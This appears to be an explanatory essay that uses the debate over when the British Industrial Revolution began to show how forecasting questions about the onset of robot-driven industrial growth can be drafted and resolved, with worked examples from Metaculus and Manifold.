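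An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose cotton output grows by 8 per cent a year and the output of all other industries by 1 per cent. If w is cotton's share of the total, industry as a whole grows by

8w + 1·(1 − w) = 1 + 7w per cent

Growth therefore reaches 2 per cent once cotton makes up a seventh of industry. Cotton's share rises every year because cotton grows faster than the rest.

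| Cotton's share at the start of 1780 | Growth of all industry in 1780 | Year when growth first reaches 2% | Output at the start of 1815 (1780 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.8% | 1783 | 3.0 |
| 6% | 1.4% | 1795 | 2.2 |
| 1.3% | 1.1% | 1819 | 1.6 |

Cutting cotton's weight from 12 to 6 per cent makes the date 12 years later, even though every industry's growth is unchanged.

The last row shows how the choice of prices can change the date. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, reports that by the late 1820s a standard piece of cotton cloth cost about a fifth as much, relative to other goods, as in the early 1780s. Valuing all output at 1820s prices would therefore count the cotton of 1780 at a fifth of its original value. That cuts cotton's share from 6 to 1.3 per cent and moves the date from 1795 to 1819. Both sets of prices are legitimate, so anyone who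 sets a threshold for the growth of industrial output has to say in advance which year's prices to use.

The choice of weights affects the date less if the test looks for a change in the growth rate instead of a fixed level of growth. *Localized or Generalized Growth?* (Pereira, 2010) tested both kinds of index for the most likely break between 1750 and 1800. In a version of Hoffmann's index, growth rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per cent a year in 1780. In a version with Crafts and Harley's weights, the break came only seven years earlier, in 1773, though the rise was much smaller, from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent.

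### Six centuries of output

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors extended the evidence much further back, with yearly estimates of output from 1270 to 1870, for England until 1700 and for Britain afterwards. Harley accepts their finding that output per person rose by about 60 per cent between 1650 and 1750, before the usual date of the Industrial Revolution. He adds that around 1600 two thirds of men worked in farming and a fifth in manufacturing, but by the mid-eighteenth century about 40 per cent worked in each.

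Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, looked for breaks in these estimates by fitting straight trend lines to them. They found that output per person grew by 0.03 per cent a year until 1663, 0.84 per cent until 1707, 0.27 per cent until 1822 and 1.03 per cent after that. Growth in total output rose from 0.6 to 2.0 per cent a year around 1781, four decades before the last break in output per person, because the population was also growing fast.

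These dates are less exact than they look. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, starting from Broadberry's account, and then checked that nearby years did not fit better. A team led by David Greasley extended the same estimates of output per person to 2011, allowed only two breaks, and found them in 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills also tried a method that lets the trend bend gradually. Its margins of error were so wide that no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant, even between the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century.

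### Reading productivity from wages

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoid estimates of total output for most of their period. They infer productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from given inputs, from wages and population. Because land is fixed, labour has diminishing returns, so more workers mean lower wages. In its simplest form, their equation is

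w = φ + a − α·l

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and population, φ is a constant and α measures how sharply wages fall as the population grows.

They estimate α by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s, before and after the Black Death, the plague that struck England in 1348. This gives an α of 0.7. If the population halved and productivity did not change, wages should rise by 62 per cent, because 2^0.7 is 1.62. If wages rose by 80 per cent instead, productivity must have risen by 11 per cent.

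By 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and wages as in 1300, so productivity could hardly have grown in between. During the seventeenth century, wages began to exceed the level expected for a population of that size. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

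Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the first date from the data but fixed the second in advance. Their simplest model gives a 60 per cent chance that the first break came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680, while their fuller models support 1600 more strongly. In a March 2023 draft, they had the faster growth begin in 1770 and put the two rates at 3 and 6 per cent a decade.

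The size of the second speed-up depends on how they treat land. If they assume that land stayed as important as before, productivity grew by 16 per cent a decade in the early nineteenth century. If they allow its importance to fall, the figure is only 5 per cent. They estimate that 10 per cent more land would have raised output by about 5 per cent in 1760, but by less than 3 per cent in 1860. Land mattered less because steam engines ran on coal, whereas horses needed pasture and fires needed woodland.

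Land limited growth in 1760 as labour does now, and coal gradually loosened that limit. This is the closest historical parallel to what robots might do. Bouscasse and colleagues detect the loosening from rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 even though labour and capital grew so fast that land should have become very expensive. If robots were loosening the limit set by labour, the equivalent sign would be wages that rose only modestly while machines multiplied.

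The next table sets the main dates side by side.

| What sped up | When | Growth a year before | Growth a year after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 1600 | 0% | 0.2% | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| Output per person | 1663 | 0.03% | 0.8% | Crafts and Mills |
| Industrial output | 1773 | 0.7% | 1.7% | Pereira |
| Total output | 1781 | 0.6% | 2.0% | Crafts and Mills |
| Cotton yarn | 1781 | 3.1% | 7.9% | Pereira |
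| Iron | 1790 | 1.7% | 8.1% | Pereira |
| Productivity, again | 1810 | 0.2% | 0.5% | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| Output per person, again | 1822 | 0.3% | 1.0% | Crafts and Mills |

The earliest and latest dates proposed for the start are more than two centuries apart. Better data alone would not resolve the disagreement, because people who mean different things by "start" can all be right.

Cotton and iron production sped up three or four decades before the last break in output per person, but at about the same time as total output. Total output is the better comparison for robot-driven growth, because it concerns how much a country can make. Sector data may therefore give less warning of a speed-up in total output than the usual story of the Industrial Revolution suggests.

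### The case for a real break

Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, argue that the lower growth figures hide a radical change, partly because the data are poor. The weights used in the figures are based on estimates of how many people worked in each trade, which could be wrong by as much as 60 per cent even for large groups. The figures leave out much of metalworking, chemicals and engineering, and small firms left few records. Women and children did a growing share of factory work, but the sources mostly list men.

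Berg and Hudson also object to dividing the economy into a modern sector and a traditional one, as the cotton example does. Cotton manufacturers often spun yarn with steam power and then paid people to weave it by hand at home. Some kept doing so long after power looms were available. Robots could similarly combine with manual work if automating one stage of production created more of it at the next.

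National totals can also hide a regional boom. British wool output rose by a seemingly modest 150 per cent during the eighteenth century, while Yorkshire's share rose from around 20 to around 60 per cent. Yorkshire's output must therefore have grown about 7.5-fold, while output in the rest of the country rose by only a quarter. National figures could likewise hide robot-driven growth that began in one industrial region.

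Berg and Hudson think productivity is the wrong measure for dating the start of the Industrial Revolution. Early machines broke down often and soon became obsolete, and workers needed time to learn how to use them. Productivity growth seems to have followed the rise in patents by about 40 years.

The errors in the data weaken every precise date, including any that Berg and Hudson might prefer, and do not alone show that growth was faster. Pereira's results give Berg and Hudson some support, because growth also sped up in linen, paper and woollen cloth between 1773 and 1781. But growth in paper rose only from 1.4 to 1.7 per cent a year, and his test could place a break only within the half-century he gave it. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviews the later research and still finds a gradual acceleration. The regional evidence is harder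 to dismiss because it is compatible with slow national growth.

### What people saw at the time

The leading economists of the period did not expect lasting growth. Adam Smith, whose *Wealth of Nations* came out in 1776, thought a country would eventually acquire its "full complement of riches" and stop growing as good investments ran out. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. David Ricardo expected in 1817 that both wages and profits would suffer as farmers turned to poorer land.

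Smith had a good precedent in the Netherlands, which he thought was close to the limit of its growth. Wrigley reports that by 1700 a third of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, more than the 27.5 per cent in England a century later. In the 1670s about 40 per cent of Dutch workers were in farming, the same share as in England in 1800. Yet the Dutch economy then stopped growing. Using either measure to date the start of modern growth would have produced a false positive in the Netherlands.

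Wrigley thinks that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo understood the limits of an economy that got its food, fuel and most raw materials from the land, but missed that coal was removing them. They knew about the new machines. Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his main book because he was concerned about jobs. But according to Mokyr, most economists of the time rejected the idea of sustained growth, largely on theoretical grounds.

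People closer to industry were more impressed. In 1814 the merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote of the "wonder and astonishment" that the past thirty years of manufacturing had caused, which puts his starting point at about 1784, almost the same as Deane and Cole's. Robert Owen, who ran cotton mills, wrote in 1820 that the increase in productive power had been enormous but nobody could estimate it accurately "for want of proper data". Britain didn't hold its first census until 1801, so for most of the eighteenth century nobody could have calculated output per person.

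They could have watched particular industries and inventions instead, but some of these would have been better guides than others.

- **Cotton imports** were probably the best sign. Customs officers recorded about 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1760 and 22 million in 1787, so imports doubled roughly every nine years.
- **Steam engines** spread quickly from a small base. Their total power rose from about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800, when waterwheels still supplied over three times as much. Later estimates suggest that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1800, and about 0.4 points after 1850.
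- **Coal** showed how unusual Britain was, but not when growth sped up. In the early nineteenth century Britain mined seven times as much as the whole of continental Europe, according to Wrigley. But Pereira found no break in coal output between 1750 and 1800, because it had been growing steadily for so long.
- **Patents** are ambiguous. Historians often date their rise to about 1757, but Pereira found no clear break in the second half of the century.

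A careful observer in 1800 could therefore have known that the cotton industry was growing very fast, but not how much it mattered to the whole economy or how long the growth would last. Mokyr thinks that even in 1815 nobody could have told whether the progress was temporary.

### How far the comparison goes

Britain is a single case, and later industrialisations were not independent of it, because other countries could copy British machines. They also do not clearly repeat the British pattern. Berg and Hudson cite Crafts's analysis of industrial output in seven countries, in which only Britain and Hungary had a prolonged rise in trend growth. They take this result as a reason to distrust the figures. If the figures are right, a test for a lasting rise in growth would have missed industrialisation in Germany and Russia.

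Growth during the Industrial Revolution was also far slower than the growth that Davidson and Hadshar expect from robots. Crafts and Mills estimate that the trend growth of total output peaked in 1857 at under 2.3 per cent a year, a doubling time of 31 years. That rate is far below any threshold for explosive growth.

Faster growth would make some of the disputes less important. If cotton in the two-sector example had doubled every year, halving its weight would have moved the date by about one year instead of 12, and using 1820s prices would have moved it by a little over two years instead of 24. But if a robot boom grew only as fast as cotton did, economists could argue about its start date for decades.

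People living through a robot boom would also have far better data than Owen did. Historians had to reconstruct the British figures long afterwards from sources such as manorial records, customs books and wage accounts. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, for example, uses the accounts of fourteen firms to calculate output per worker and per spindle. Even so, some basic facts are still missing.

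Anyone watching for the start of robot-driven industrial growth would lack the historians' hindsight. When Crafts and Mills dated a break in growth to 1822, they had 91 years of later data to confirm that the faster growth had lasted. Someone looking for the same break in 1830 would have had only eight years of it.

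## Forecasting questions and expert judgement: turning the start into something that can be resolved

A forecasting question must have one answer by a known date, whereas historians can keep debating when the Industrial Revolution began. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users give probabilities, which the site combines. On Manifold, they trade with play money called mana, and the market price serves as the probability. Someone then resolves each question, which means declaring the answer, so anyone who writes a question about the start of robot-driven growth must decide in advance what would count as the start.

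### What a question needs

A question about whether the world will pass a million new robots a year by 2030 needs a named source. China's statistics bureau seems to count many machines that the IFR leaves out, so their counts could lead to different answers. The question also needs a deadline for the event and a later date for resolving it, because the IFR publishes each year's count the following September.

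Sources change their methods, so a question needs a rule for revisions. For example, if a question had asked whether China's robot density would pass 400, the IFR's correction would have changed the answer from yes to no. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, about Epoch AI's index of AI ability, has such a rule. If Epoch AI changes its method, the person resolving the question uses the latest official scores, and may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous if their meaning has changed. Using the latest figures corrects old errors but can make the answer depend on the day someone looks it up, while using the first published figures settles the question sooner but makes any error permanent.

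A question also needs a fallback in case the source stops publishing, because a named source, a number and a date may not be enough. According to Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, a list of one forecaster's questions, the site annulled a question about the World Bank's price for liquid sulphur in June 2026, which 57 people had forecast.

When no agency measures the relevant quantity, someone has to judge how a forecasting question resolves. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) is a long list of proposed questions, some labelled as possibly unresolvable. One is how long it would take to go from automating 15 per cent of labour to automating 60 per cent. The list suggests a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best estimate. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion, so they would need to know who was on it.

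### The Manifold question on an industrial explosion

Manifold's *Industrial Explosion before 2040?* is the existing question closest to the hypothesis. In December 2025 it stood at 60 per cent, but only three people had traded, for 35 mana in total, so the figure means very little. By then, 640 people had traded 540,000 mana on Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, which has a 2030 deadline and stood at 49 per cent.

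To resolve yes, the question requires real manufacturing output per head to rise three- to tenfold within about ten years, in the world or in a very large region. A threefold rise takes growth of 12 per cent a year, and a tenfold rise takes 26 per cent. Another clause requires growth well above that of any earlier industrialisation. The fastest-growing East Asian economies reached about 12 per cent a year with human workers, so a threefold rise might not be enough. If output per head in a large region rose fourfold, two fair-minded people could resolve the question differently.

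The deadline could also exclude a real explosion, because the evidence must be available by 1 January 2040. In the earlier example, robot-built factories start with 0.1 per cent of world output, or about 0.6 per cent of manufacturing, and double their production every year. At that rate, world manufacturing output per head would take a little over eight years to triple. If this growth began in January 2032, output would triple a few months after the deadline.

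The clause on machine-built capacity matters most for the onset, but it sets no numerical threshold. It requires a "large share" of new capacity to come from plants where machines do "most of the crucial work". The pump factory described earlier could pass or fail, because machines did most of its work as measured by the hours people used to spend on it, but not as measured by cost. The clause does rule out "isolated pockets of automation", which excludes FANUC's robot-building robots.

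Two more clauses depend on experts. Major institutions must attribute most of the growth to AI and robotics, and economic historians must largely agree that a new industrial era has begun. If these experts took as long to agree as economists did about the productivity gains of the 1990s, the question could resolve "no" while an industrial explosion was under way.

The question's author decides how it resolves and has promised not to insist on every detail. This leaves room for common sense, but traders have to guess what one person will think in 2040. The exclusions are clearer. A boom in one sector doesn't count, and neither does rapid progress in software while factories stay much as they are, so today's spending on data centres could not make the question resolve yes.

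### The Epoch AI series on Metaculus

Narrower questions are easier to resolve. In April 2026, Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of robotics questions alongside Denain and Rivière's report. Metaculus lists ten questions in the series. The table gives forecasts from early December 2026 for eight questions, nearly all from that series.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will an army use at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
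| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| How many criteria for widespread household robots will the US meet before 2033? | 3.8 | 18 |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
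| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
| What is the most drone deliveries in any year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

Five of the eight questions have fewer than 20 forecasters, so a few newcomers could change the forecast. The questions with more forecasters are not stable either. Metaculus' forecast that any national military or state-affiliated armed forces will deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots was 40 per cent in June, from 46 people. Its forecast that Russian or Ukrainian forces will deploy 1,000,000 unmanned ground vehicles was 30 per cent in August, from 22 people.

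None of these questions is about when robot-driven industrial growth begins. The one on building a house comes closest, because an industry that builds its own factories needs construction. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is similar, and in June, nineteen people put the date at August 2030. But both questions are about what robots can do, and firms might take years to use them that way.

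Forecasters have already missed a similar distinction. The yearly State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because companies would struggle to find paying uses for them. They may still struggle, but investment roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* concludes that a robotics forecast must specify whether it concerns technical ability, repeated use, costs or funding.

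By that standard, the questions about $100 billion companies and a $500 billion project are about funding. The project would be a striking sign, since $500 billion is about 30 times what the world spends on industrial robots in a year, but a government can announce funding and never spend it. The reducer question is about market share, which Chinese makers could increase without the world making any more reducers. Total reducer shipments would be a better guide to how fast robot production could grow.

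One older question does imply explosive growth. Metaculus' *When will the market for industrial robots reach $100 trillion in size?* (2024) has an estimate of October 2040, based on only five people's forecasts. To reach that size by then from the IFR's $16.7 billion, the market would have to double about every 15 months.

### Low thresholds and weak proof

The Metaculus question *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* requires 1,000 robots of an identical model by the end of 2027. In the comments, one forecaster doubted that 1,000 was mass production, and another replied that it would be for fighter jets. Tesla may already have passed that number. IIoT World (2026) puts Tesla's fleet at an estimated 1,000 to 1,200 in mid-2026, with none sold, and quotes Elon Musk as saying that the robots were mainly for learning and collecting data. The question also requires the robots to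 act autonomously, so the answer may still be open. Even a clear yes would be no evidence that the robots did useful work.

People in the industry mean very different things by "mass production". An investor told Fortune (2026) that humanoid makers could not "really go into mass production" without more demand, although they had shipped over 13,000 robots the year before.

The Tesla question accepts "credible reports" as proof, which could include company claims. In July 2024 one forecaster put the chance at 99.9 per cent, citing Musk's aim to have at least 1,000 robots working in Tesla's factory in 2025. In April 2026 Musk called the 2026 production rate "literally impossible to predict", according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026).

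Company totals can also be hard to reconcile with outside counts. Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* reports that AgiBot, a Shanghai firm, sold its 10,000th humanoid in March 2026, while the research firm Omdia counted 5,168 AgiBot deliveries in 2025. Figures in The Wire China's *China says 100,000 humanoid robots will march off production lines this year* (2026) imply that AgiBot and its rival Unitree together sold about 1,000 in 2024. AgiBot would therefore have had to sell nearly 4,000 in the first quarter of 2026, about three quarters of its 2025 total. That is possible in an industry growing this fast, but audited accounts would be better proof. Unitree should now publish them, since it listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in August, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

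Loose wording can raise a forecast by itself. A Metaculus forecast from 112 people gives a 74 per cent chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030. The reasons they list for expecting the question to resolve yes include uncertainty about the criteria.

### A drafted question

The draft below uses the earlier test of an eightfold rise in output without extra human hours. It combines a condition on how fast output grows with one on who does the work.

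> Will any large economy raise its output of machinery eightfold within ten years, without using more human labour, by the end of 2040? The question resolves yes only if one economy meets two conditions over the same period. First, its yearly output of machinery and equipment, adjusted for inflation, must be at least eight times as large in the last year as in the first. Second, people must have worked no more hours to produce the last year's output than the first year's, counting hours at machinery makers and all their suppliers, at home and abroad, including hours spent building and repairing their plants. The period must begin in 2025 or later, last no more than ten years and end by 31 December 2040. The economy must have made at least 5 per cent of the world's machinery in 2025, and the European Union counts as one economy. Output figures come from the production index of the United Nations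 Industrial Development Organization or, if it no longer exists, from the economy's own statistical office. Hours are calculated from official labour statistics and the OECD's international input-output tables. If the tables for the last year are not out, the latest ones are used, together with audited staff numbers from the ten largest machinery makers and their main suppliers. Figures for both years must follow the same method and are taken as they stand on 30 June 2044, ignoring later revisions. Where sources conflict or are missing, three economists decide by majority. The site names them, and a substitute for each, when the question opens. Company announcements do not count as evidence. If the economists cannot tell whether hours rose, the question is annulled.

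Either condition alone would give false alarms. American tank makers in the Second World War would have met the rate condition, but with far more workers. A declining industry that cut staff would meet the hours condition while making fewer machines. Both conditions must hold in the same economy because otherwise a boom in China and job losses in Germany could together resolve the question as yes.

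The weakest part of the draft is the adjustment for inflation. If statisticians overestimated the yearly improvement in machines by 5 per cent for ten years, a fivefold rise would look like an eightfold one. The question could also miss robot-driven growth in a single province, just as national figures hid the boom in Yorkshire wool.

### How to learn something before 2044

Someone who answered the drafted question today might wait over 17 years for the result. Conditional questions can give information sooner. Suppose a milestone for 2030 is that robots install and wire most of a new production line at a machinery plant. Forecasters give this a 20 per cent chance. They think the drafted question has a 40 per cent chance of a yes if the milestone happens and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Their overall forecast should then be

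0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

The forecast would move to either 40 or 5 per cent at the end of 2030, depending on whether the milestone had been reached. If the two conditional forecasts were 13 and 12 per cent instead, the milestone would hardly be worth watching. The number of robotics companies worth over $100 billion might be a milestone with that little effect on the forecast.

Forecasters can treat the draft's two conditions the same way. If they gave the rate condition a 15 per cent chance and both conditions together a 6 per cent chance, they would imply a 40 per cent chance that such fast growth, if it came, would need no extra human labour.

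Forecasting sites usually annul a conditional question when its condition fails. Metaculus' *What size of army will Ukraine be limited to* (2022) presupposed a deal with Russia. There was no deal by the end of 2023, and the site annulled the question after 214 people had made forecasts. Asking two questions, one conditional on the milestone being reached and the other on it not being reached, ensures that one condition is always met.

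A chain of milestones spreads the information over several years, and Manifold has a simple one for the number of humanoids made. *Will 10K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* has a threshold below Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025 alone. *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* usefully counts only robots that can lift a 5 kg box and carry it 10 metres. *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* stood at 76 per cent in December 2025, with 19 traders. But every question in the chain counts only humanoids made, so even a million would not show whether people or machines had built them.

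A more useful chain would move from the number of robots to who does the work.

| Milestone | Earliest answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Makers produce over a million humanoids in 2028 | 2029 | IFR |
| The human hours needed to set up a factory robot fall to half their 2026 level | 2030 | A new survey of integrators |
| Machine-tool makers keep 5 per cent of their output for their own plants | 2031 | Trade associations |
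| A large economy doubles machinery output in two years without extra human hours | 2033 | Production and labour statistics |

The first threshold is well above the present trend. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will slow to a doubling time of about nine months and reach roughly 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. At that pace, production would reach about 500,000 a year by the end of 2028, so a million would mean a clear acceleration. They expect robots that build robots to speed up production only after the first few waves, so the humanoid count comes early in the chain.

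One missed milestone should lower the forecast, but not to zero. For example, if Drexler is right about simple specialised machines, industry could grow very fast with few humanoids.

### What Cotra and Lee would count as evidence

In their 2026 exchange, Cotra and Lee forecast when AI would become self-sufficient, meaning it could keep itself going and multiply without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

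Lee is cautious because of his experience reporting on Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements. Six years earlier, he had written that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but that still hasn't happened. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots.

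Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She leans towards thinking that humanoids lack good brains more than good bodies, in which case better AI could soon make existing robots useful. She also takes seriously the possibility that growth will come from tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines designed by AI systems, and counting humanoids would give no warning of that.

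Over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable those robots are. Cotra also wants a graph of improvements in robotic hands, and she would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee points out that a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be profitable, and he thinks it is hard to predict when reliability will be good enough. But if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they were mediocre, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong.

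Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine" because he expects specialised robots to take over only 95 to 99 per cent of a job. He expects a person to do the rest while companies expand the whole system. Cotra would count progress by any kind of robot, but accepts that the last step might need humanoids or something more exotic.

Cotra's broader sign is better for dating the onset of robot-driven growth. An industry that expands while machines do 99 per cent of the work fits the definition even if it always needs a few people. In the future Lee describes, robot-driven growth could therefore begin much earlier than his median of 50 years, so that median is not a forecast of when it will begin.

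A question about repairs could test their disagreement sooner. For example, by the end of 2029, will any company have run 1,000 humanoids in paid factory work for a year with fewer than four repairs per robot, according to audited records? Suppose Cotra gave this a 60 per cent chance and Lee 15 per cent. If the answer turned out to be yes, someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should then put the chance that Cotra was right at 80 per cent. The data would be hard to get. State of AI is also watching maintenance and how often people have to step in, but IIoT World reports that Tesla publishes no figures on how much of the time its robots are working.
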